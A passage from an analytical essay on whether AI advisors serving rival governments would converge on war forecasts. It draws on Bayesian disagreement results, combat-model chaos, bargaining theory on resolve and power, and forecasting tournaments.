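The advisors who watched the exercises agreed on what a successful crossing meant. Suppose instead that D and S clash on their border, and both advisors receive the same report that D's drones destroyed a column of S's tanks. Before the report, both put the chance that D would win a full war at 0.5. Advisor 1 thinks an army that would win the war does this in 60 percent of such clashes, and an army that would lose does it in 20 percent. Advisor 2 suspects that armies spend scarce drones on tanks mainly when they are short of artillery shells, so it puts the figures at 30 percent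 for a winning army and 40 percent for a losing one. After reading the report, advisor 1 raises its forecast to 0.75 and advisor 2 lowers its forecast to 0.43. The river crossing report led to the same two forecasts, but here the advisors began with the same forecast. In Aumann's model they still had different priors, because a prior covers how likely each report is as well as who would win.

More reports increase their disagreement. If D's drones succeed in 60 of the next 100 clashes, advisor 1 becomes almost certain that D would win, and advisor 2 becomes almost certain that D would lose. Advisor 2 has allowed for only two success rates, 30 and 40 percent, so it attributes the extra successes to luck and picks 40 percent, its figure for a losing army. Even at that rate, 60 or more successes would occur less than once in ten thousand times. Advisor 2 has broken Blackwell and Dubins's condition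 by giving no probability to a long-run rate of 60 percent.

A sensible advisor would begin to doubt its own figures well before the hundredth report. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (2016), the published version of their 2006 paper, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz studied agents that have such doubts from the start. They found that even a little doubt can cause a lot of disagreement in the long run.

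A military version of their main example uses border clashes that either side can win. Advisor 1 works for D and has a prior of 2/3 that D would win a war. It expects D to win about 70 percent of clashes if D is the stronger side and about 30 percent if D is the weaker. Advisor 2 works for S and has a prior of 1/3 that D would win. Its corresponding figures are 60 and 40 percent. Each allows a margin of one percentage point around its figures. Each also assigns a 1 percent chance that clashes provide no evidence about the war, in which case any rate is as likely as any other. They then watch enough clashes to establish the rate beyond doubt.

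| Share of clashes D wins | Advisor 1's forecast that D would win the war | Advisor 2's forecast that D would win the war | Optimism gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | almost 1 | 1/3 | about 2/3 |
| 60% | 2/3 | almost 1 | about −1/3 |
| 50% | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 40% | 2/3 | almost 0 | about 2/3 |
| 30% | almost 0 | 1/3 | about −1/3 |

An advisor learns who would win only if the rate is one it expected. Otherwise it decides that the clashes were uninformative and goes back to its prior. The forecasts therefore end up at least about 1/3 apart at every possible rate. (In two rows, the advisors disagree because each is pessimistic about its own side, which makes a deal easier.) Each advisor is almost sure that it will learn the truth and the other won't, so both expect to disagree forever. They do agree about how often D will win future clashes, as the merging theorem requires. The disagreement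 remains if the margins are narrower and the 1 percent is smaller. It also remains if the expected rates are as close as 61 and 60 percent, as long as the margins don't overlap.

The sharp edges of these margins are artificial, but disagreement can last without them. Suppose D wins 70 percent of clashes. Advisor 2 expected 60 percent if D is the stronger side and 40 percent if it is the weaker, so it missed by either 10 points or 30. If it thinks misses follow a narrow bell curve, the smaller miss is overwhelmingly more likely, so it becomes sure that D would win and agrees with advisor 1. If it instead thinks the probability of a miss falls only with the square of its size, the smaller miss is nine times as likely as the larger one, however narrow the curve, and its forecast that D would win rises from 1/3 to only 0.82. The optimism gap is then 0.18, which would rule out a deal if the combined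 cost of war was 0.16. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that in a class of cases, disagreement lasts when agents think large surprises are fairly likely, as under the second assumption, and disappears when they treat them as exponentially rare. An advisor that has studied military history would probably expect large surprises.

In one of their examples, weapons inspectors are looking for a secret nuclear program. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence of a program, and residue at three sites is close to proof. But if the inspectors find residue everywhere they look, they should start to suspect their instruments. Two advisors could agree about the first three sites and still disagree about the thirtieth, because one began to distrust the instruments sooner.

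The result shows only that agreement isn't guaranteed. For any standard learning model, some pattern of tiny doubts produces lasting disagreement, but the proof gives no reason to think that real advisors would have those doubts. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that when the doubts are small, the agents' beliefs become very close and stay close for a long time before they separate. Early evidence is coarse, and both agents read it roughly the same way. If the advisors had a long enough shared record, only this middle period might matter to their governments, but the record of past wars is probably too short for the advisors to reach it.

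### How few wars there are

A dataset described in Military Strategy Magazine covers 492 major battles in 62 interstate wars fought between 1900 and 2003. Sixty-two wars can be too few to settle a disagreement between theories of victory. Suppose one theory implies that armies whose junior officers can act on their own initiative win 60 percent of their wars, and a rival theory implies that they win only half. Suppose also that exactly one side in each of the 62 wars had such an army, that nothing else confounded the comparison, and that those armies won 37 of the wars. That record would be about 3.2 times as likely under the first theory as under the second. Two advisors that initially gave the first theory probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would move to 0.88 and 0.58, so the difference between them would shrink only from 0.40 to 0.30.

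Battles provide less evidence than their number suggests, because there were about eight per war, and battles in the same war share armies, commanders and weapons. If the same armies had won 295 of the 492 battles, the odds would favor the first theory by more than 18,000 to 1, but only if each battle were a separate test. An army can also win battles and still lose the war. Older cases may be a poor guide too, even when the data are sound. Coalitions fighting side by side made up nearly a quarter of the sides in the whole record, but more than half after the Cold War.

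Political scientists enlarge the sample by adding militarized disputes, which include threats, shows of force and border clashes as well as wars, but experts disagree about the record of these disputes. *Small Coding Changes, Big Consequences for CoW MID Findings* concerns a proposal to revise thousands of entries in the standard list and drop cases that historical sources don't support. Palmer, D'Orazio, Kenwick and McManus checked some of the revisions and accepted most of those, but argued that none of the proposed revisions, including the ones they hadn't checked, would alter scientific findings. The other team maintains that the consequences are large, although both teams are expert and have the same documents.

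Forecasts of how disputes end have been poor, partly because scholars measured power badly. The usual measure is the capability ratio, which divides one country's score on an index of national capabilities by the two countries' combined score. The index averages a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel output, energy use, soldiers and military spending. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that the ratio was "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarized disputes.

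Kenkel and Carroll then built a better measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, from the same underlying data. According to the notes published with their replication files, they filled gaps in the capability data several times over with plausible values (multiple imputation), trained a set of machine-learning models on the completed data, and combined the models' predictions. The score predicted outcomes about ten times better than the ratio. Because the ratio had added almost nothing to guessing, a tenfold gain could still leave many outcomes hard to predict.

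Carroll and Kenkel put the new score into 18 earlier analyses that had used the ratio to control for power. It usually improved the fit, including on cases held back from the estimation. They also repeated a 2008 study of how power and the division of benefits affect the risk of conflict, and reached a different conclusion. With the new score, conflict is always most likely when the state that gets the least from the current division is much stronger than its rival, as the bargaining theory suggests.

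The data were the same, so the whole improvement came from how Carroll and Kenkel combined them. Two governments with identical data could therefore make very different forecasts if one used a crude method. Superintelligent advisors would both do better than the ratio, which should bring their forecasts closer together. Choosing among good methods would be harder, because several models usually fit a small set of cases about equally well but can disagree about a new case.

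Kenkel and Ramsay's *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025) starts from the idea that a coalition's strength isn't the sum of its members' strengths, because partners compete and leave the work to one another. The paper uses a single model of how coalitions bargain and fight, along with data on how disputes escalated and ended, to estimate how effectively each country uses its resources. The estimates depend on the model of bargaining, so an advisor that doubted the model would get different estimates from the same disputes.

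### Simulated wars

An advisor with too few real wars to learn from could simulate more. Armies have long used wargames, in which officers play the commanders on both sides, and combat models, which calculate the course of a battle from equations or rules. An AI advisor could run either millions of times.

In the best-known equations, which Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, each side loses troops at a rate that depends on the number of enemy troops and the effectiveness of their weapons. The winner is the side with the larger product of weapon effectiveness and the square of its troop numbers. Suppose S has 1,000 tanks and D has 800 better ones. D's tanks have to be 1.5625 times as effective as S's for an even battle, since 1.5625 × 800² = 1,000². Two advisors that use these equations and estimate the ratio at 1.5 and 1.6 would therefore be certain of opposite outcomes. The National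 Academies refer readers to work on the "fundamental ambiguities" in using and calibrating these equations.

A model can also behave erratically when both advisors agree on every input. Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991), in *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, a report for the research organization RAND, studied a simple model in which commanders decide whether to send reinforcements according to the state of the battle. They found that giving one side more force often led to a worse result for that side. Suppose a commander calls up the reserves once a fifth of the front line is lost, and they take two days to arrive. A few extra guns might hold the losses just below a fifth for another day. The commander then calls the reserves a day later, and the enemy breaks through before they arrive.

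Dewar and colleagues linked these reversals to chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow until they change the outcome. Larger and more detailed models had the same problem. Many modelers claim only that their models can show which of two forces is better, even if they can't predict a battle. But *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997) explains that this claim holds only if adding force never makes a side's result worse. Rules for retreating can have similar effects. In the model in *Convergence, oscillations, and chaos in a discrete model of combat* (2002), the defender's withdrawal strategy makes the course of the battle jump abruptly, and the fighting can settle down, swing back and forth or turn chaotic. Julian Palmore adds that chaos in the computation itself can make combat simulations unstable, so two advisors might get different winners by running the same model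 on different computers.

One remedy is to run the model many times with slightly different starting conditions and count the wins. If D wins 6,200 of 10,000 runs, its chance in the model is 0.62, give or take about half a percentage point, and another advisor that varied the conditions in the same way would get nearly the same number. But someone has to decide what to vary and by how much. *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models* (Lucas, 1997) shows that results can change substantially depending on where a modeler adds randomness and how much. Running the model ten million times would shrink the half-point margin to almost nothing, but it wouldn't show which of these choices was right.

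The governments would also enter different facts. In the air defense example, D knows about a flaw that S doesn't, so even a program both governments had approved would return 0.7 in D's capital and 0.4 in S's. Each side's secret war plans also include its rules for sending reinforcements, which made the outcomes erratic in Dewar and colleagues' model. S's advisor knows when S's generals would call up the reserves but has to guess when D's would. A wargame has the same weakness, because the officers playing the enemy behave as their own side imagines the enemy would.

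Simulations would probably agree most closely on the physical parts of a war. Governments can fire missiles at armor plate as often as they can afford, and foreign wars supply more data on how weapons perform. Advisors with similar data should reach similar figures for ranges, hit rates and fuel use. There are far fewer tests of how commanders make decisions and when troops stop obeying them, and advisors can check their models of this behavior only against the same few real wars.

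### Chance and ignorance

Chaos in battle would prevent advisors from predicting the winner, but it wouldn't make them disagree about each side's chances, just as everyone puts the chance of heads at 50 percent for a fair coin that nobody can predict. If the outcome of a war depended on whether a storm arrived that week, and both advisors thought a storm as likely as not, both would put D's chances at 0.5 and their governments would have a full bargaining range.

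The advisors don't have to disagree just because they are ignorant, either. Suppose two models of modern war fit the past about equally well. Under the first, in which drones decide battles, D wins with probability 0.8. Under the second, in which artillery does, D wins with probability 0.3. If both advisors think the models are equally likely, both put D's chances at 0.55. They disagree only if they give the models different probabilities. If D's advisor gives the drone model a probability of 0.7, its forecast for D is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. If S's advisor gives the drone model only 0.3, its forecast for D is 0.45, so it puts S's chances at 0.55. The optimism gap is then 0.20, which is enough to prevent a deal when the combined cost of war is 0.16.

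The gap equals the difference in the advisors' trust in the drone model, 0.4, multiplied by the difference between the two models' forecasts, 0.5. The forecasts are closer together when chance plays a larger part in the war. Suppose that, because of weather and luck, D would win with probability 0.6 under the drone model and 0.45 under the artillery model. The gap then falls from 0.2 to 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06, and a deal is possible again. But luck also makes it harder to learn from past wars which model is right. If D won a similar war against someone else, the victory would favor the drone model by only 1.3 to 1, compared with 2.7 to 1 under the original figures.

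A government also needs to know what kind of uncertainty its advisor's forecast reflects. If a forecast of 0.55 reflects only luck that neither side can foresee, D's advisor has the same forecast, and S can safely offer the least that D would accept. If 0.55 is instead the average of 0.8 and 0.3, and D knows from secret drone tests which is right, S faces the gamble in Slantchev and Tarar's model, where a low offer leads to war if D is strong.

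## Uncertainty about resolve compared with uncertainty about military power

A government that tests drones in secret learns something about its military power that its rival doesn't know. It may also know how much it is willing to suffer to get its way, which weapons tests can't measure. Rival advisors would find it harder to agree about this willingness than about military power.

D's chance of winning, p, depends on both sides' forces, and each government knows its own forces better than its rival's. If S learns that D's drones work, it has to lower its estimate of its own chances, and a war is then worth less to S. Learning about D's resolve has no such effect, because S expects 1 − p − c_S from a war, and that doesn't depend on D's cost, c_D. S cares about c_D only because it determines what D will accept. D also holds almost all the evidence about its own resolve. If the advisors pooled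 what they knew about the two armies, both might revise their forecasts, but if they pooled what they knew about c_D, S's advisor would do nearly all the revising, and it would have to rely on claims from a government that gains by seeming more resolute than it is.

### Agreeing about the odds and fighting anyway

Suppose both advisors put D's chance of winning at 0.5, and both governments accept that figure. War would reduce S's expected payoff by 0.1. It would reduce D's by 0.05 if D is resolute and by 0.35 if it isn't. Only D knows whether it is resolute. A resolute D would accept any offer of at least 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, and an irresolute D would accept any offer of at least 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15. S therefore has two sensible offers: 0.45, which D would accept in either case, and 0.15, which D would accept only if it is irresolute.

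| S's offer to D | If D is resolute | If D is irresolute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | D accepts and S keeps 0.55 | D accepts and S keeps 0.55 |
| 0.15 | D fights, and the war is worth 0.40 to S | D accepts and S keeps 0.85 |

If q is the probability that D is resolute, the low offer is worth 0.85 − 0.45q to S on average, which is more than 0.55 whenever q is below 2/3. If S's advisor puts q at 0.4, the low offer is worth 0.67, S makes it, and war follows 40 percent of the time. S is taking the same kind of gamble as when it didn't know D's strength, but here the optimism gap is zero throughout. The advisor will recommend the low offer even if its 40 percent estimate is exactly right.

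S's advisor could prevent most of these wars by judging D's resolve accurately, but its judgment would change S's offer only if it were right more than 75 percent of the time. If it identifies D's type correctly 70 percent of the time, a finding that D is resolute raises q from 0.4 to only 0.61, which is still below 2/3, so S makes the low offer anyway. If it is right 80 percent of the time, the same finding raises q to 0.73 and S makes the high offer. War then happens only when the advisor mistakes a resolute D for an irresolute one, which is 8 percent of the time.

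The example gives D only one chance to answer. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008) point out that in most models of this kind, D must either accept the first offer or fight, which rules out the offers and counteroffers of real diplomacy. In their model, one side doesn't know the other's costs, but both can keep making offers and either can start a war at any point. In one equilibrium, war never happens, because resolute and irresolute governments either both accept an offer or both refuse it and make the same counteroffer.

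S might also ask D whether it would fight. Fearon considers why German leaders did not settle the matter this way in July 1914, when they were backing Austria against Serbia and needed to know what Russia and Britain would do. They did hear from Russia on 21 July, when its foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. But three days earlier the German foreign secretary had written that there was bound to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia would have blustered whether or not it meant to fight. When the German ambassador in London began to report that Britain might join in, the German chancellor suspected another bluff. He also avoided pointed questions about British intentions, because they might have revealed how strongly Germany supported Austria's plans. That may be why the British foreign secretary gave no strong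 warning until 29 July, when Austria and Germany could no longer back down easily.

### What any bargaining procedure can achieve

Results from one model often disappear when the rules of bargaining change, so Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), looked for results that hold under any rules. They required only that agreements be voluntary, meaning that either side can always choose to fight instead. They relied on the revelation principle, which the economist Roger Myerson proved in 1979. Under this principle, any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure has the same outcome as a simpler procedure in which each side privately reports its secret to a neutral referee, the referee applies a fixed rule, and neither side gains by lying. Proving that no such referee can guarantee peace therefore proves that no bargaining procedure can.

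If the two sides know p and are unsure only of each other's costs, an arbitrator can always keep the peace by giving each side a share equal to its chance of winning. In the example, D and S each get 0.5. Both prefer this to war, which is worth 0.45 to a resolute D, 0.15 to an irresolute D and 0.4 to S.

If the terms are to prevent war in every case, though, they can't depend on resolve. If a resolute D could expect a larger share than an irresolute one, every irresolute D would act resolute to get it, since doing so would carry no risk of war. Fey and Ramsay prove that a more resolute government can expect to do better than a less resolute one only in procedures that carry some risk of war. They also prove that, under any rules, a government with lower costs of war expects to do at least as well as one with higher costs, and runs at least as great a risk of fighting.

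It is harder to keep the peace when the two sides know each other's costs but not each other's strength. Fey and Ramsay's bargaining game, in which each side's strength lies between 0 and 1 and war costs each side 0.1, can illustrate their general result. The strongest possible government expects to beat an opponent of average strength with probability 0.625, so after costs it expects 0.525 from a war. A procedure that always kept the peace would have to give a government the same average share whatever its strength, since otherwise weak governments would pose as strong ones. Each side's share would have to be at least 0.525 to satisfy its strongest possible government, but two such shares add up to 1.05 and the prize is worth only 1, so no arbitrator, mediator or negotiating process can guarantee peace in this game. If war cost each side 0.125, an equal split would be just enough. At a cost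 of 0.1, an outside power could make up the difference by adding 0.05 to the prize, but when the costs of war are low the necessary subsidy can approach the value of the whole prize.

Fey and Ramsay conclude that uncertainty about costs "may be relatively benign" compared with uncertainty about strength. This is probably the finding most favorable to the optimistic view of AI advisors. If the advisors agreed on p and both governments believed them, the governments would have a rule for dividing the prize that worked whatever their resolve. But the result doesn't give them a reason to adopt it. S gets 0.5 from the arbitrator and 0.67 on average from its gamble, so an advisor loyal to S would recommend the gamble. S might accept the rule years beforehand, before it knew whether it would be the one making offers, but both governments would then have to keep to it in the crisis.

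### When resolve changes the odds

The arbitrator's rule relies on the assumption that resolve doesn't affect p. This is reasonable for a short war that one army wins outright. But many wars end because one side decides to stop, and then the winner depends partly on which side is willing to fight longer.

Suppose both advisors agree about each side's material strength. They put the chance that D destroys S's army in the first year at 0.1, and the chance that S destroys D's at 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.6, neither army collapses and the war goes on until one government gives up. D's chance of winning is then 0.1 plus 0.6 times the probability that D outlasts S. D's advisor, which has seen the cabinet's private papers, puts that probability at 0.8, while S's advisor puts it at 0.4. D's advisor therefore gives D a 0.58 chance of winning, and S's advisor gives it 0.34. The optimism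 gap of 0.24 comes entirely from their disagreement about resolve, and it is enough to rule out a deal if the combined cost of war is 0.2.

In a war like this, D's resolve also affects what S can expect from fighting. D wins with probability 0.7 if it is certain to outlast S, and with probability 0.1 if it is certain to give up first. If S thinks the two cases equally likely, it puts D's chance of winning at 0.4. A D that would outlast S wants at least 0.7 minus its cost of fighting, and S will concede at most 0.4 plus its own cost of fighting. If the two costs add up to less than 0.3, no procedure can guarantee peace. Uncertainty about resolve is then as hard to deal with as uncertainty about military power, because the two sides don't agree on a p for the arbitrator to award.

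Rosen (1972), in *War power and the willingness to suffer*, treated the readiness to bear losses as part of a country's power in war. The United States was then losing the Vietnam War, although it had far more of everything that analysts could count. It had more than 500,000 troops in Vietnam at its peak. About 58,000 of them died in the war, while the Vietnamese government later put military deaths on the communist side at 1.1 million. Dean Rusk, secretary of state during the escalation, said in a television interview in July 1971 that he had thought North Vietnam was very likely to pull back or negotiate seriously. By May 1971, American support for the war had fallen to 28 percent, its lowest point, according to Eichenberg (2005), in *Victory Has Many Friends*. American combat troops left in 1973, and the North won in 1975. A forecast based on material power would have picked the wrong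 winner because it left out which side would stop fighting first.

Resolve differs somewhat from the capacity to carry on, which Mastro and Siegel (2023) call resilience. A government may be determined to keep fighting but lack the means, while a weak insurgency may be able to absorb losses for years. Mastro and Siegel add that powerful states often win without resilience, because their enemies cannot do enough damage to test it. An advisor could estimate resilience much as it would estimate power, from fuel stocks, factories and the military-age population. It would have much less evidence of whether a government would use those resources.

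American forecasts for Ukraine in 2022 went wrong on this point. Before Russia's full-scale invasion that February, US officials expected Kyiv to fall within days, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told members of Congress that it could fall in 72 hours. Ukraine held the city, and Russian forces withdrew from the area after about five weeks. In March, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight because he thought they were less ready than they should have been, and called this a bad assessment on his part. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, said at the same hearing that the agencies had expected Russia to underestimate Ukrainian resistance but had done less well at predicting the Russian army's own problems.

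The forecasters had misjudged both will and power, and the two mistakes are hard to separate even in hindsight, because Ukrainian resistance and the failures of the Russian attack each partly caused the other. Russian leaders had also planned for a quick victory, so Washington's and Moscow's forecasts of the first weeks were fairly similar, and both were wrong. Six months earlier, American agencies had made the opposite mistake in Afghanistan, where the government and its army collapsed sooner than expected. An advisor couldn't correct for errors like these by always assuming that armies will fight harder than they seem likely to.

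### Whether an advisor could read a rival's resolve

Leaders often talk about their resolve, but a rival's advisor should learn little from their speeches, because a loyal advisor would help its own government sound determined. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2013) shows that even a statement that commits a government to nothing can be informative if it concerns how much the government wants. In Trager's model, a high demand makes a state look readier to fight for a better outcome, provided that both sides share the benefits of avoiding war and that a believable high demand doesn't guarantee success. A government that would settle for half takes a risk by demanding everything, because a rival that thinks half won't satisfy it may not offer half. In the example with the 0.15 and 0.45 offers, S keeps all the benefit of avoiding war when it guesses D's type correctly, so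 Trager's condition fails and D's words would again be uninformative.

A government's spending is better evidence of its resolve than its speeches. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making promises that voters would punish it for breaking as five common ways for a government to back its statements with spending or political risk. An advisor that could read a rival's whole budget might notice spending on hospitals near the border and on years of imported grain. But the rival's advisor would know that its purchases were being watched, and some preparations are cheap enough to fake. Others show that a government could endure a long war, but not that it would be willing to.

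Polls measure a public's willingness more directly, but people answer them before the suffering starts. A 1999 survey asked Americans for the highest number of US military deaths they would accept in a war to keep Iraq from getting weapons of mass destruction. According to an article on the History News Network, the answers suggested that they would tolerate more casualties than even the worst predictions for Iraq. Many Ukrainians told pollsters before the invasion that they would resist, and they did. But the same answers can support different forecasts, because scholars disagree about why support for a war falls. Eichenberg notes that many accounts play down the public's aversion to casualties. Some analysts of Vietnam nevertheless concluded that support inevitably declines as casualties mount. Others found that casualties had little effect in Korea and Vietnam, and that support collapsed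 when Americans stopped expecting to win.

If expecting victory sustains support for a war, a forecast can help cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose S's public will back a long war only if it thinks S has at least an even chance, and that S would win 70 percent of the time with public backing and 20 percent without it. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.2 would each be correct if the public believed them, because the public would back the war in the first case but not in the second. Two advisors that agreed about both armies and about how S's public thinks could therefore give different forecasts without either making a mistake. If S's advisor assumes the public will back the war and D's advisor assumes it won't, S puts its chances at 0.7 and D puts its own at 0.8, so the optimism gap is 0.5.

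In *Resolve in International Politics* (2016), the political scientist Jonathan Kertzer explains resolve partly by the situation and partly by lasting traits, such as patience, attitudes to risk and concern for honor. An advisor could estimate these traits from a leader's whole career. But most leaders face few crises, and Fearon observes that reputation can make a government's statements believable only if similar situations are likely enough to recur. A successor with different traits may also take office during a war.

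Governments don't always know their own resolve. In January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, publicly left South Korea outside the line the United States would defend in Asia. When North Korea invaded that June, President Truman decided within days to fight. Fearon mentions that people attribute this war to North Korea's misjudgment of American willingness to fight. But an honest American official, asked that spring whether the United States would fight for South Korea, might have given the wrong answer too.

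Uncertainty about resolve is less likely to cause war when both sides share it than when one side has private information. Suppose that in the earlier example, where both sides accept p = 0.5, D doesn't know its own resolve either. Both governments think there is a 40 percent chance that war would cost D 0.05 and a 60 percent chance that it would cost 0.35. D's expected cost is 0.23, so it accepts any share above 0.27. S offers that and keeps 0.73, which avoids war. Now suppose an advisor studies D's leaders and public and tells D its true cost. If S knows that D has learned its cost but not what the cost is, S again gambles on a low offer, and war follows 40 percent of the time. On average, D gains nothing from learning its cost.

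The peaceful result requires D to answer S's offer before D learns how much it cares about the stakes. But Truman decided to defend South Korea after the North had attacked. If D discovers its resolve only when it reads the ultimatum, S faces the original gamble, and no advisor on either side could have told S with certainty how D would respond.

### Which kind of uncertainty causes more wars

People have blamed many wars on misjudged resolve. Fearon's examples include Hitler's misjudgment of Britain and France, Japan's expectation in 1941 that the United States would not fight a long war in the Pacific, and the American failure to foresee that China would defend North Korea. Fey and Ramsay use the 1973 Arab-Israeli war to illustrate uncertainty about power. After 1967 nobody doubted that Israel would defend itself, but Egypt and Syria were unsure how well it would cope with a surprise attack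 on two fronts. Fey and Ramsay contrast this with Britain in the 1930s, which knew a fair amount about German armaments but not how far Hitler would go.

One war can involve both kinds of uncertainty, so counting such cases would not settle which kind matters more. In 1950, American officials misjudged whether China would fight, partly because China had hidden its army, which also led them to misjudge the battle that followed. A country's willingness to fight depends on what it thinks it can achieve, so a rival that underrates the country's power will usually underrate its resolve as well. Similarly, Berrier inferred from Ukraine's poor preparation in 2022 that its will to fight was weak.

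In the bargaining game from Fey and Ramsay's 2016 paper, uncertainty about power can also lead to war when neither side is optimistic, because governments with poor prospects risk war to show that they aren't even weaker. Advisors that made both governments more cautious would therefore not remove this cause of war.

### What fighting teaches

Fighting may bring two forecasts together when talking can't. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) models a war in which two sides take turns making offers and fight a battle whenever one refuses. Each battle moves the front by one objective, and a side that loses all its objectives must accept whatever terms the winner imposes. One side doesn't know whether its opponent is weak, moderately strong or very strong.

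S learns from both the battles and the bargaining. D can't fake the result of a battle, but a single result is weak evidence. Suppose S wins 70 percent of its battles against a weak D, 50 percent against a moderate one and 30 percent against a strong one, and at first thinks the three equally likely. If S wins five of the first ten, the probability that D is moderate rises only from 33 to 54 percent, and the probabilities that D is weak or strong fall only to 23 percent each.

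A refusal can be much more informative. If S makes an offer that a weak D would accept and a stronger one would not, a refusal rules out the weak type. Together with the same ten battles, the refusal raises the probability that D is moderate to 71 percent. Slantchev argues that studies of war had paid too much attention to the battlefield and too little to the bargaining, because the willingness to keep fighting may reveal more than the fighting does. In his equilibrium, a weak D accepts S's first offer. A moderate D refuses it and makes a counteroffer that S accepts. A strong D makes a demand it knows S will reject, fights another battle to prove its strength, and then receives an offer that any type would accept. In a 2006 correction, Slantchev reported a mistake in how the proof calculated S's beliefs, so this exact sequence is less certain than the general argument.

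Slantchev's principle of convergence is that fighting stops being useful once the two sides can learn nothing more from it. They need to agree on how likely each outcome is, but not on who will win, and neither has to expect defeat. This would explain why most wars end in a settlement and few in total victory. It also implies that wars last longer when the two sides begin with more uncertainty. Weak governments do better under uncertainty than they would if their rivals knew how weak they were, because they receive offers meant partly for stronger governments, while strong governments suffer the losses of the battles that prove their strength.

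In Slantchev's model, S is uncertain about power, but battles are a poor test of resolve. If D's army is the same whether or not its government is resolute, the battles go the same way, and S learns only from D's decision to keep fighting. Suppose a resolute D never gives up and an irresolute one has a 20 percent chance of giving up each month. If S starts with q, the probability that D is resolute, at 0.4, q is 0.57 after three months of fighting and passes 2/3 only in the fifth. An irresolute D that guessed S was about to make a better offer would have a reason to hold on for another month, which would slow S's learning further.

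*Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (Powell 2004) compares the two cases in a model where each battle carries a risk of military collapse. D may be hiding either its cost of fighting or its strength. If D is hiding its strength and is probably weak, there is some chance that the two sides fight at least one battle before they settle. S can find a battle worthwhile in this case because a weak army is more likely to collapse in it. If D is hiding only its cost of fighting, S doesn't have this reason to fight, because that cost doesn't affect D's chance of collapse.

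Mastro and Siegel's model implies that when a state at war opens negotiations, its enemy becomes more likely to think the state can't endure much more and to escalate in response. Offers and counteroffers also reveal so much that Slantchev considers this a reason to delay talks until after an armistice. Even if advisors could settle a war in an afternoon by exchanging offers, they might therefore have to wait for one of their governments to risk making the first offer.

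Some wars continue after the rivals have little left to learn about each other. Fearon's *Fighting rather than bargaining* starts from the expectation that fully rational rivals would learn quickly and settle, which makes long wars hard to attribute to private information. Pure commitment problems don't fit the record either. Wars caused by them should end only in military defeat or when something outside the war makes a deal enforceable, but most wars between states, and perhaps a third of civil wars, end in negotiated settlements. Slantchev's *The Power to Hurt* (2003) shows that even states that know everything about each other can fight a costly war in equilibrium, under assumptions that otherwise favor peace.

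A government may remain uncertain about its rival's resolve throughout a war. *Slow to Learn* (2018) examines a government that doesn't know how much its rival wants to conquer it. When the two sides can bargain only through a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, this uncertainty works the same way as uncertainty about who would win. When they bargain while fighting, beliefs don't converge as they usually would, and the government never fully learns which type of rival it faces. A rival that wants a province and a rival that wants the whole country may win the same battles and refuse the same offers, so a better advisor would have no more evidence to tell them apart.

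## How far human forecasters converge when they share information

People who meet the conditions of Aumann's theorem can't keep disagreeing once their forecasts are common knowledge. Researchers have run trials that come fairly close to those conditions, with skilled forecasters, months of discussion and rewards for good arguments. The best of these trials were about the risk of human extinction rather than war, but the participants had much the same task as two advisors comparing estimates, because they had to explain their probabilities to people who had reached very different ones.

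### Four months of argument about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, generalists who had done unusually well at predicting events over short periods. The other 89 were experts, mostly on particular dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Each person first made forecasts alone, on questions drawn from a list of 59. Superforecasters then discussed their answers with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could submit new forecasts. Finally, each group of superforecasters joined a group of experts to argue again before making their last forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process.

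The organizers gave prizes for written explanations that helped other people forecast more accurately. They could score forecasts about the next few years against what happened, but they could not wait until 2100 to award prizes. For the distant questions, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for correctly predicting what other forecasters will predict.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's forecasts in four months. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

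The two figures differ by less than three percentage points, which would hardly matter in a forecast of who would win a war. But the experts' odds are about eight times the superforecasters'. If two advisors' odds differed by the same factor in an evenly balanced war, each could give its own side a 0.74 chance of winning. The optimism gap would be 0.48, about as large as the one between Russia and Japan in 1904.

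Some of the difference may come from how people handle very small probabilities. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. The forecasters were more used to probabilities than the public, but the organizers didn't test whether the answer format affected them too.

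About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts and about a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out before the end. One superforecaster wrote afterwards that the discussion had stopped being useful after a couple of weeks and was spread too thinly over the 59 questions. Others blamed tiredness and the reliance on written comments.

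Karger and colleagues think the result would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no outcome will prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the next few years. Those participants also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

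### Two camps look for what would change their minds

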